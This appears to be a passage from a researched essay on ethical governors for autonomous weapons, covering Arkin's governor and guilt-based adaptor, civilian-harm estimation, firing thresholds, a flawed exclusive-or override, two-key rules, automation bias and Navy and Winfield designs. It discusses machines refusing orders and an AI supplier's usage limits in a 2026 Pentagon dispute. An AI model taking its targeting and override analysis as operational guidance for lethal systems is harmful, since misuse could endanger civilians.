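The team did respectably, finishing fourth out of eleven. But the improved system correctly judged whether a casualty could move normally, which matters most for *hors de combat* status, for only 8 of the 20. The robots could also approach their casualties, who were unarmed. An armed drone would usually be further away, and some of the people below would be hiding from it.

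*ATRACT* (2026) reports a better figure from the air, with software that classified the actions of casualties in drone video with 85.7% accuracy. The system is meant to help medics decide whom to treat first, and a person checks the results. An error rate of one in seven is much easier to accept there than in a weapon. Medical rules that fill in missing signs with assumptions are also riskier in a weapon. A medic who wrongly assumes that someone is badly hurt wastes a few minutes, whereas the same kind of error in a drone may kill someone who can no longer fight.

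### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who objected to the word "guilt", made the most direct attack on Arkin's assumption about discrimination. He argued that a robot's sensors might detect a human being but not "much else". He also argued that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, because the 1977 protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. He added that even a robot with perfect sensors would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what it saw. He called the governor a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from other systems that did not yet exist.

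The next year, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replied to campaigners for a ban, including a group Sharkey had helped to found. He accepted that recognising targets in the field and recognising people who are *hors de combat* were "profound technological challenges". He thought machines could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier, and argued that people had once doubted supersonic aircraft too. He expected success first in wars between states and in narrow missions, and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

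Sharkey's claim about sensors is much weaker now, because software can classify what people in drone video are doing, and it learns categories from labelled images without a written definition. But somebody must still label the training images, which requires knowing who in them was a civilian. His point about common sense is also weaker, because language models can reason about unfamiliar scenes, although no public test shows that they reason well enough to decide whom a weapon may kill.

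Sharkey's view of the governor was correct, and Arkin did not really dispute it. They still disagreed about what to do while the evidence was missing. Sharkey wanted a ban because armies could not rely on machines ever matching soldiers at discrimination. Arkin thought a ban would stop research that might save lives, but the moratorium he supported would also have kept these weapons out of use until the evidence existed. The 2026 results do not provide that evidence, so under both positions, such a weapon still should not be fielded among civilians now.

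### Estimating civilian harm before an attack

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm before planned attacks, and a governor would probably inherit their methods. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the American one in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). Analysts check whether the weapon's effects could reach civilian buildings or other protected objects. If so, they look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or a different direction of attack. If the risk remains, they estimate casualties, which in simplified form means multiplying three numbers:

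expected casualties = people present × share of the building affected × chance that a person there is hurt

The number of people in a building is usually taken from tables of typical population density for each kind of building by day and by night. Suppose the table gives five people for a house at night, the blast would affect half of the house, and half of the people in that part would be killed or injured. The estimate is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 casualties. If the family is hosting a wedding and 40 people are inside, the same attack would kill or injure 10 on average. A machine can easily do this arithmetic, but its estimate will be too low unless somebody notices the wedding.

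US forces have also used a non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes as a way of setting thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. When estimated harm has exceeded this value, the decision has typically gone to a more senior commander. Arkin's governor has a similar limit but blocks the shot when the estimate exceeds it.

The standard estimate of deaths does not normally include those from secondary explosions, when a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. It also omits slower harm, such as disease after an attack cuts off a town's water, and cannot count people who happen to be driving past. Analysts assume that the weapon works and that they have identified the target correctly.

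In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Planners had expected no civilian deaths. The explosives in the factory detonated, destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission that reported in January 2025 criticised the defence ministry for knowing too little about the area, where displaced families were living. A governor using the same estimate would have approved the strike, because the expected harm would have been within its limits.

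There is little published evidence on how often these estimates fail. *Targeted Killing and Accountability*, by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal (2014), gives US military figures showing that fewer than 1% of planned strikes that went through the estimation process harmed civilians. When strikes did harm civilians, 70% of cases came from a failure to identify the target correctly, 22% from weapon malfunctions and 8% from a deliberate decision to accept the harm. The journalist Azmat Khan (2021) later analysed more than 1,300 of the military's own casualty reports for the *New York Times* and visited some of the places they described. The reports cited misidentification in only about 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. McNeal's and Khan's figures cover different campaigns, and both start from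 harm that the military had recorded or examined, so neither gives a reliable error rate. But McNeal's figures and Khan's site visits both suggest that misidentification is a major cause of civilian harm.

Misidentifying targets also corrupts the governor's estimate of civilian harm. If the perception system labels twenty wedding guests as fighters, the estimator does not count them as civilians. It therefore predicts no civilian harm, and the governor easily approves the attack.

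People the detector misses have a similar effect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a road-scene detector tested in unfamiliar conditions erred mostly by missing objects. If a weapon's detector misses a possible target, the weapon holds fire, but if it misses a child beside the target, the expected harm falls and the weapon becomes more likely to fire. The certainty threshold does not prevent this, because the detector assigns no certainty value to a person it has missed.

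Sharkey separates the "easy" part of proportionality, choosing a weapon that reduces civilian harm, from the "hard" part, deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack. In his example, the right bomb might reduce the deaths from an attack near a school from 200 children to 50. Software can find that bomb, but someone still has to decide whether killing 50 children would be excessive. Arkin's governor leaves that judgement to the people who fill in its table of tolerated harm. Better estimates would make the table work as intended, but they would not show whether its limits were lawful.

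### Counting the dead afterwards

The adaptor depends on the robot's battle damage assessment, which can easily miss casualties. Damage to a building is often visible from the air, but people under the rubble are not, and relatives may bury the dead before anyone from the attacking force arrives.

*The Uncounted* (2017), by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in the *New York Times Magazine*, is the best-known study of what such assessments miss. They visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and witnesses, inspected the damage and asked the American-led coalition to check whether it had bombed those places. In a sample of 103 coalition strikes in three areas, about one in five had killed civilians. That is about 31 times the rate implied by the coalition's own figures, which was one in 157.

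The three areas had all been under Islamic State control and were not a random sample of Iraq, so the true national rate could be well below one in five, but the choice of areas is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The coalition has also acknowledged far fewer civilian deaths from its campaign in Iraq and Syria (about 1,400) than the monitoring group Airwars estimates (more than 8,000). Airwars relies heavily on local reports, some of which nobody can confirm, but the coalition relied heavily on aerial video, which may miss civilians who are there.

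Assessments can also take a long time. On 29 August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators had followed a car for hours and mistaken its driver for a terrorist. The military first described the strike as successful. Although there were many journalists in the city, it took 19 days and several press investigations before the military admitted the error. The Dutch government did not publicly accept responsibility for the Hawija bombing until 2019, more than four years afterwards. An assessment from the air within minutes of a strike is a very different source of information from an inquiry on the ground months later, and the adaptor would usually have only the first in time to use it.

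In Arkin and colleagues' published demonstration of the adaptor, ground forces, not the drone, found the two dead noncombatants. Without them, the adaptor would have counted only the damaged building, and the first strike would have added 18.75 (0.75 × 25) to the guilt score instead of 57.75. The group does not give the score at which the drone lost the use of its bombs, so the drone might have kept it.

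The drone also might not have halted after the second strike. In the demonstration that strike brought the score to 100, so it must have added at least 42.25. If the first strike had added 18.75 and the second exactly 42.25, the total would have been 61, and the drone would have kept using at least some of its weapons. The total could have been even lower if there had been no ground forces at the second site either. Autonomous drones are most useful where an army has no soldiers, so nobody will be there to correct the count.

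Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an adaptor recorded the deaths from only one in 31 strikes that killed civilians, the ratio in Khan and Gopal's study. Each recorded strike like the first one in the demonstration adds 57.75 points, so two would halt the drone completely. If the other strikes added nothing, the drone would make an average of 62 strikes that killed civilians before it stopped. Its guilt score would be zero for about half of those strikes, and a commander might take this as evidence that the weapon was working well.

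Misidentification is even harder for the adaptor to detect. A drone that has mistaken wedding guests for fighters predicts no civilian deaths, and if it uses the same labels after the strike, it counts none. The difference is zero, so the adaptor does nothing. This is one of the worst errors the weapon can make, and the adaptor can respond only if someone outside the system reports that the dead were civilians.

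Part of the problem is that the adaptor treats missing information as evidence that no harm occurred. A better adaptor would distinguish "no civilians died" from "nobody has checked". After each bomb, it could provisionally withdraw the remaining bombs until a person or an independent sensor had examined the site. A person would have to restore the weapons, which fits the principle that the adaptor may restrict force on its own but not expand it. The drone would be less useful, because some sites would remain unchecked for days. The guilt score should also remain open to updates after the mission, so that a report arriving three weeks later could still ground drones running the same software.

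### Where to set the threshold

Poor information makes it tempting to set a very high certainty threshold. A stricter threshold does prevent wrongful attacks, but the weapon also misses more lawful targets. With invented error rates for the town of 5,000 people, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Combatants flagged (of 100) | Combatants missed | Civilians wrongly flagged (of 4,900) |
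|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99 | 1 | 245 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 98 |
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Very strict | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold spares 88 civilians from being flagged but misses 15 more combatants, which most people would accept. The last step spares 9 more civilians but misses another 30 combatants. Holding fire can also cause harm, because the missed combatants may go on to kill people, including civilians.

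A simple model shows what a threshold implies. Let B be the value of attacking a real combatant and C the cost of attacking a civilian by mistake. If λ is calibrated, attacking has a positive expected value when λB > (1 − λ)C, which is the same as:

λ > C / (B + C)

A threshold of 0.95 therefore implies that a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as losing a lawful target, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. The law sets no such ratio. It presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, but it doesn't give a percentage at which doubt begins. The model is still useful, since a commander who picks 0.95 only because it sounds careful ought to know what it implies.

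Machines that describe images can similarly either answer or decline to answer. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five models on pictures of battlefield medical treatment. The model that recognised the most treatments (85%) refused only 26% of the questions it should have refused. Another recognised 74% of treatments but refused 93% of those questions. The second model would be the better starting point for a weapon, but tests that report only how often a machine is right will tend to favour models like the first.

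A strict threshold also causes the weapon to abandon more of its lawful attacks once they are under way. Suppose that readings of λ for a real tank average 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With τ at 0.95, about 2% of readings fall below the threshold. If the weapon stops at the first low reading and takes 20 independent readings during its approach, it will abandon about 37% of its attacks on such tanks. Raising τ to 0.96 increases this to about 97%.

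The designer should set a low threshold for counting civilians around a target, even though the threshold for confirming that the target is lawful should be high. A detector that must be 95% certain before it counts someone as a civilian will leave many people out of the harm estimate, so the estimate should include any shape with even a 10% chance of being a child. The weapon would then sometimes hold fire because of a dog or a pile of clothes. That caution is reasonable in a village but perhaps unnecessary at sea.

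None of these settings stays correct when the weapon moves to a new place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, about earlier work on road scenes, that a threshold tuned on familiar images does not guarantee any particular rate of missed objects in unfamiliar conditions. A threshold that wrongly flags 10 civilians in one town could wrongly flag 100 in another where farmers carry rifles and the dust is thicker. Before relying on the weapon in a new area, a force would have to test it there, with the warhead disarmed, against people whose status had been independently established, but in many wars nobody could establish that status.

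## Operator overrides and responsibility

No military can test a weapon everywhere it might be used, so someone has to decide to launch it while some doubt remains. In the Georgia Tech design, the responsibility advisor records that decision and any override during the mission.

### Accepting a mission

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan described the advisor in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* in 2009. Operators learn the standing prohibitions during training, and the advisor displays a prohibition again only if it has changed since then. Only an obligation can authorise the robot to kill, so the operator must read and accept every obligation before launch.

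The prototype had five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server standing in for the military's data network checks these details.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library that a commander has already screened.
3. The advisor displays each obligation in plain text. After each one it shows related cases from the news, with a summary, the laws that applied and a relevance rating.
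4. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

The full design also included expert ethicists' views on similar past missions, to give the operator a second or third opinion. Arkin and colleagues described the advisor as "partially implemented". Its pre-mission authorisation worked, but the override interface remained a concept.

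To test the prototype, an experimenter posed as a new user and set up two missions. One was the cemetery gathering. The other came from a video in which an American Apache helicopter fires on three men who have a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and someone then tells the pilot to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times, which shows only that it could retrieve stored text. The group planned to test whether users obey the law more often with the advisor than without it, but the final report to the Army later that year mentions only a prototype and a demonstration.

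The advice may not make much difference. In the prototype, the user accepted an obligation by clicking "next", and people often click through such screens without reading them carefully. Careful readers could also be misled, because they accept a constraint's text description while the governor enforces its logical form. The two can differ, as they do in the museum rule. In an obligation, a mismatch could authorise attacks that nobody knowingly accepted. The advisor could reduce this risk by also showing the operator a few sample scenes and what the rule would do in each.

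### Reversing the governor's answer

The governor normally sets permission to fire (PTF) from the constraints. An operator's override reverses the result:

final PTF = governor's PTF ⊕ override

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's PTF | Override | Final PTF | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The robot holds fire |
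| False | True | True | The operator forces a shot that the governor blocked |
| True | False | True | The robot may fire |
| True | True | False | The operator stops a shot that the governor permitted |

The operator can stop a shot instantly from the console. Arkin compared the control to a big red "don't shoot" button in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

Overriding the system to fire is deliberately slow. The advisor lists each prohibition that the shot would breach and explains why, citing the underlying law if asked. The operator must check off each breach separately. If violations remain when the operator pulls the trigger, the system displays a warning and requires a second pull. It also reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, Arkin and colleagues regard the machine as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility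 for what it does.

The formula has a dangerous flaw, because the override reverses the governor's output, which can change while the override is on. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy, but the operator thinks the vehicles look wrong and presses the stop button. Both inputs are true, so the robot holds fire. The convoy then drives up to a mosque, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the final value becomes true and the robot can fire, even though the operator has pressed stop and the governor no longer permits the attack.

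The system could avoid this by clearing the override whenever the governor's answer changes. A safer solution is to use separate inputs for forcing and stopping a shot:

final PTF = (governor's PTF ∨ force) ∧ ¬stop

The stop input now blocks the shot whatever the other two values are.

The exclusive-or also reverses the governor's whole answer, even though the operator checks off rules individually. An operator who checks off only the museum rule should still be bound by the rule on surrender, but the reversal bypasses both. It would be better to remove only the museum rule and have the governor check the shot again.

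### Two keys

To force the weapon to fire, two different authorised people must send separate messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the weapon itself. Arkin and colleagues adapted this two-key rule from safety guidelines for unmanned military systems. They suggest that the two people should be the operator and the operator's immediate superior.

Changing the encoded law in long-term memory also requires two keys. The change affects every later mission, so it should have at least as much protection as an override that forces a shot. Whoever writes a constraint must accept responsibility for its wording before the military can use the constraint.

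Requiring two keys for an override is a good defence against one reckless operator or a stolen password, but a much weaker one when two people agree to break the law. If the pilot in the Apache video was willing to obey, and the person giving the instruction held the other key, the rule would not have protected the wounded man. A military lawyer outside the chain of command would make a better second keyholder, although finding one in time could be difficult.

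An operator can also lift the ethical adaptor's halt during a mission by accepting responsibility. This is harder to justify than forcing a single shot, where the operator at least knows the target. Lifting the halt returns weapons to a machine that has already done more harm than it predicted, before anyone knows why, and the operator becomes answerable for attacks on targets nobody has yet seen. The operator could still have a good reason, for example if the drone is the only support for soldiers under fire. Requiring two keys and a time limit of a few minutes would keep the override from lasting for the rest of the mission.

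### Should anyone be able to force a shot?

Arkin and colleagues based their case for the override on Walzer, who argued that leaders may break the law of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt. On their reading of Walzer, the machine should always obey the law and leave any exception to humans. But the treaties contain no such general exception, so a commander who relied on Walzer could still be guilty of a war crime. The group was also uneasy about the override, and wrote that it might be wise to leave the option to force a shot out of the design.

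If commanders can override the governor and force a shot, it mainly restrains those who want to be restrained. The second key and the report to lawyers might deter some of the others, but only if somebody reads the reports and prosecutes. Without an override, the machine may refuse a lawful order. For example, the museum rule forbids attacking a tank that is shelling civilians from beside a museum, even though the law might allow the attack. People could die because an engineer chose too large a distance.

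It is probably better by default not to let commanders force the weapon to fire, because they can often give the task to a human crew or a remotely piloted drone. The weapon's refusal then only delays the attack, and the person who fires is clearly responsible. This argument gets weaker as armies replace crews with autonomous weapons, and it fails where jamming prevents remote control. A compromise would be to allow overrides of rules that are stricter than the law, such as the required distance from museums, but never of the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. These limits would still bind only the people in the field, since the government that owns the weapon can load new rules.

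Moshkina and Arkin report in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* that 59% of respondents to the project's survey would let a robot refuse an unethical order, while 25% would not. Support was about the same among respondents with military experience, at 60%, but lower among those with policymaking experience, at 49%. Arkin adds in the final report that Americans were less willing than others to allow a refusal.

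The sample was badly skewed. Only 430 people gave usable answers, and 54% of them had experience in robotics research. Most had volunteered after seeing the survey advertised in places such as robotics newsletters, online groups and magazines. When Moshkina and Arkin wrote to 268 legislators in Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied. Many of the people who abandoned the survey stopped at the questions about when it was acceptable to use soldiers and robots, which the researchers attribute to discomfort with the subject. The survey therefore probably lost some of the people most troubled by armed robots. Its questions also covered refusing *unethical* orders, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would feel about a robot that refused a lawful order by mistake.

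### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine because the operator can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for a machine's actions if they could not sufficiently control it, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

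The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for deaths that may be war crimes. He considers whether that could be the programmers, the commander or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make mistakes, and they did not choose its targets. The commander sent the machine into battle, but if it is truly autonomous, the commander's orders did not determine whom it attacked. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

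Arkin and colleagues reply that explicit rules and recorded acceptance let an investigator find out who wrote the rules of engagement, who translated them into constraints, who accepted them and who overrode them. They kept neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components, and intended new rules from the adaptor to take effect only between missions, after the operator had seen them. They quote Matthias's concession that people can check and correct a machine's rules as long as it stores them as symbols. They also note that cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun, already use force with some autonomy, and that few people consider them unethical. They admit it would be "naïve" to think the advisor solves every problem.

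This reply works well when a rule is wrong, but it is much weaker when the machine misidentifies a target. The trail then leads to a statement such as "target identified", which in a modern weapon would come from a neural network that nobody can read like a list of rules. The responsibility gap therefore remains for a major cause of civilian harm. A typed name doesn't close it, because the name shows who agreed to take the blame, and Sparrow's objection is that blaming this person may be unfair.

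A better answer to Sparrow is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict the result. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 100 engagements. A commander who orders 200 engagements should expect about two wrongful attacks, and can fairly be asked to justify that decision. But this argument holds only if someone has measured the error rate under similar conditions and told the commander. If the military skipped the tests, most of the blame belongs to the officials who approved the weapon. The commander and the officials may still not be criminally liable, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it.

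Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, spreads responsibility across everyone involved. Lucas, a philosopher who taught US naval officers, argues that machines cannot commit war crimes and that existing law can already deal with the people behind them. His proposals include:

- Nobody may delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight, and operators cannot give up their accountability.
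- If a carefully designed and tested weapon malfunctions, product liability law applies and the victims receive compensation.
- Developers who wilfully ignore the rules or falsify safety tests can face prosecution, including for war crimes.
- Everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the rules and sign a copy.

These rules would be a clear improvement on a single operator's signature because they cover the companies and officials who decide how much testing to do. The weakest part is product liability. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision often protects contractors who built military equipment to precise specifications the government approved. Foreign victims of an American weapon would also find it very hard to sue. Lucas's scheme would need new law to compensate victims as intended.

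In the survey, 77% of respondents held senior military authorities significantly responsible for a lethal error by an autonomous robot, and 71% held the robot's designer significantly responsible. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89% blamed the soldier and about 40% the designer. These answers suggest that an override would shift blame sharply towards whoever used it. They don't refute Sparrow, because people can blame someone unfairly.

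### Do operators check the machine?

The stop button is useful only if the operator notices that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can keep operators from noticing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed about 97% of a set of important events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only about 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

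Alan Wagner, who helped to design the responsibility advisor, later worked on an experiment much closer to the decision an armed drone's operator faces. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians and asked them to choose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained soldiers and the images were deliberately hard to judge, so the size of the effect may be different for a military crew.

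Evidence from war is harder to verify. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Anonymous officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though a check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

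A governor could make this problem worse. An operator who knows that the software has already checked the law may treat "permitted" as a legal opinion, even though the governor cannot detect a wrong label. One remedy comes from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether staff are paying attention. A drone's control station could present false targets in training or with the weapon disabled, and record how many the operator rejected. An operator who approved most of them would not be providing real oversight, whatever the mission record showed.

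### When the supplier sets the limits

Arkin's design assumes that the armed forces write the rules and hold both override keys. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised the question whether a supplier may also set limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, its rival OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

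The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that she found no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

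The majority's concern is the old objection to a filter that nobody can switch off, except that a private company now writes the filter. A supplier's limit can restrain a government that does not want to be restrained, which neither a governor nor a two-key rule can do. But voters did not choose the company, and its limits may forbid things that the law allows. The danger of an *unexpected* shutdown is separate from the question of who sets the limits. If the supplier states a limit in advance and the military tests it, commanders can plan around it, just as they plan around a missile's range. A supplier's refusal is also a weak restraint when a competitor will take the contract.

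During the case, government lawyers argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Their worry about hidden limits is reasonable, but it applies equally to hidden errors. If a commander cannot find out when a model will refuse to act, the same is true of when it will mistake a farmer for a fighter, and the commander would have little basis for accepting responsibility for what it does.

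## Other designs and how they were tested

Researchers at the US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School in California wrote missions so simple that an officer can test every possible course of events before launch. They did this to try to make the machines predictable enough for a commander to be accountable for them. Their approach is one of several alternatives to the Georgia Tech design, which Arkin himself described to Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, as "just one way to do it". The alternatives differ in where they put the check and what they examine, and they have passed very different tests.

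### Mission orders that an officer can test

The Navy researchers modelled their software on a submarine's crew. At the lowest level, routines move the rudder and set the engine speed, as sailors do. The middle level combines these actions into tasks such as searching an area, as watch officers do. At the top, in the captain's place, a short program decides which task comes next. It uses no map and does no arithmetic, because its only input is whether the last task succeeded or failed.

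Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, give these orders for an unmanned submarine:

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to task 2 | Go to task 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to task 3 | Return |
| 3. Search area B | Go to task 4 | Go to task 4 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in area C | Return | Return |
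| Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The orders allow only 18 sequences of success and failure. An officer can work through all of them at a desk by typing "yes" or "no" after each task, and the researchers published a log of three sequences. In one of these, the vehicle fails to collect its sample and the program still reports "Mission succeeded", because the orders define any safe return as a success. An officer who wanted a different definition of success would find this out before launch.

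The same orders include ethical constraints as extra checks. Before a task, the program checks whether the vehicle can carry it out without breaking a rule, such as one to stay outside a hazardous area. If it can't, the task counts as failed and the vehicle moves on to whatever the orders specify next. This check covers a whole task and continues while the task is under way, whereas the Georgia Tech governor checks a single shot.

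In one test with constraints, the tester answered "no" for area A. The program refused the search and moved on to area B, where the tester answered "no" again and the program aborted the mission. Under the written rule for this test, the vehicle should go to "Goal 4" after a refusal in area A, but in the mission orders Goal 4 is the meeting in area C. Perhaps the researchers had numbered the goals differently in an earlier version. Such a mismatch is easier to notice in a ten-line log than in a drone's behaviour at sea.

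Counting a breach as a failure was simple, but it treated two different kinds of event alike. The vehicle might sensibly try again after a pump jams, but it should not if a trawler has entered the area. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, therefore give each task a third outcome, "exception", for a constraint that the vehicle has broken or is about to break. Brutzman and Blais (2020) illustrate this in their slides, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, with a mission to help a sailor who has fallen overboard. If the vehicle reaches the area and does not find the sailor, it starts a wider search, but if it meets a constraint on the way, it stops to diagnose the problem.

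That mission has eight phases with three outcomes each, so it has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences if no phase repeats. That is too many for an officer to check, but a computer can do it easily. The project's web page, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, describes a 2020 Python program that runs such tests exhaustively.

In the mission closest to the subject of autonomous weapons, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radar signals, hoping that the fleet's armed drones will attack it. Brutzman, Blais and Wu compare two sets of orders. Under the first, the drones attack as soon as they detect the signals, which the researchers class as a war crime. Under the second, a drone must first classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, using other evidence as well as the signals, and then get a person's permission to use lethal force.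 It does not get permission, so it raises the alarm and looks for the real enemy.

The second set of orders is clearly better, but the comparison was bound to favour it because the researchers wrote the classification step so that it works. The researchers also allow a commander to give permission in advance, in case the enemy jams the radio. The drone's own classification would then be the hospital ship's only protection, and the enemy's trick is designed to defeat that classification.

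### Checking the orders for contradictions

The project also translates each mission into a list of simple statements, such as "the launch task is followed by the search task", so that standard reasoning software can look for errors. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) say the software can prove that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to break a constraint. The proof depends on a statement, which a planner types into the file, that the vehicle can recognise an approaching breach. The proof does not test whether this is true, and the researchers acknowledge that they assume it.

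The Navy project's reasoning software can overlook a missing constraint because it treats facts absent from the file as possibly true. Arkin's design, by contrast, treats any situation its rules don't cover as forbidden. If every attack task must have a constraint requiring human permission and a planner forgets to add one, the Navy software may infer that the constraint exists but hasn't been named, instead of reporting an error. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that restrictions sometimes had this kind of effect, and they were looking at another checking language to avoid it.

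The checks on the project's web page are more limited than the proofs. They list each task's branches, find the first task and look for tasks that could repeat for ever. They do not yet test whether the necessary ethical constraints are present, but the page says that future queries will.

The school's unmanned submarines *Phoenix* and *Aries* used its three-level control system at sea in the 1990s and 2000s, but without ethical constraints. The *Aries* team tested every possible outcome of its missions. In the later work, a simulator or a person at a keyboard answered the questions in the orders. The researchers also chose an easier setting than Arkin's. They point out that few civilians are found underwater, apart from "the occasional whale, marine sanctuary, drift net" and the like. The approach is probably the most practical of those described here for a long mission out of radio contact,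 provided that the vehicle can answer the questions in its orders itself.

### Simulating each action before taking it

In the roboticist Alan Winfield's design, the robot predicts the outcome of each possible action and rejects the harmful ones. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that does this a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and simulates the robot, nearby people and the surroundings.

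Their example is a person walking towards a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and the engine scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Move ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person, who stops |
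| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, accepting a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall.

Winfield and colleagues ran their experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Other e-pucks stood in for the people. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate the required 300 seconds of events in half a second.

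Alone in the arena, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot left its route and intercepted the person in every run. In 33 further runs, the researchers sent two people towards the hole at once. The robot saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14. In some runs it turned towards one person, then towards the other, and reached neither in time.

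Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this dithering to the half-second cycle. The robot could change its decision each time the engine ran, and its controller kept no record of earlier decisions. When the two people were in equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes meant that the robot detected one person's danger first and went to help that person.

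Similarly, a missile that has to abandon its attack and can reach either of two empty fields might keep switching between them until it can reach neither. The remedy, as with a halt that keeps switching on and off, is to require a good reason before the machine changes its choice.

Winfield and colleagues used real robots, but the hole was virtual, cameras around the arena tracked every robot's position, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. They had also programmed the layout of the arena in advance. The experiment therefore tested prediction and choice under nearly perfect information. An e-puck that drives straight ahead is also much easier to predict than a frightened person.

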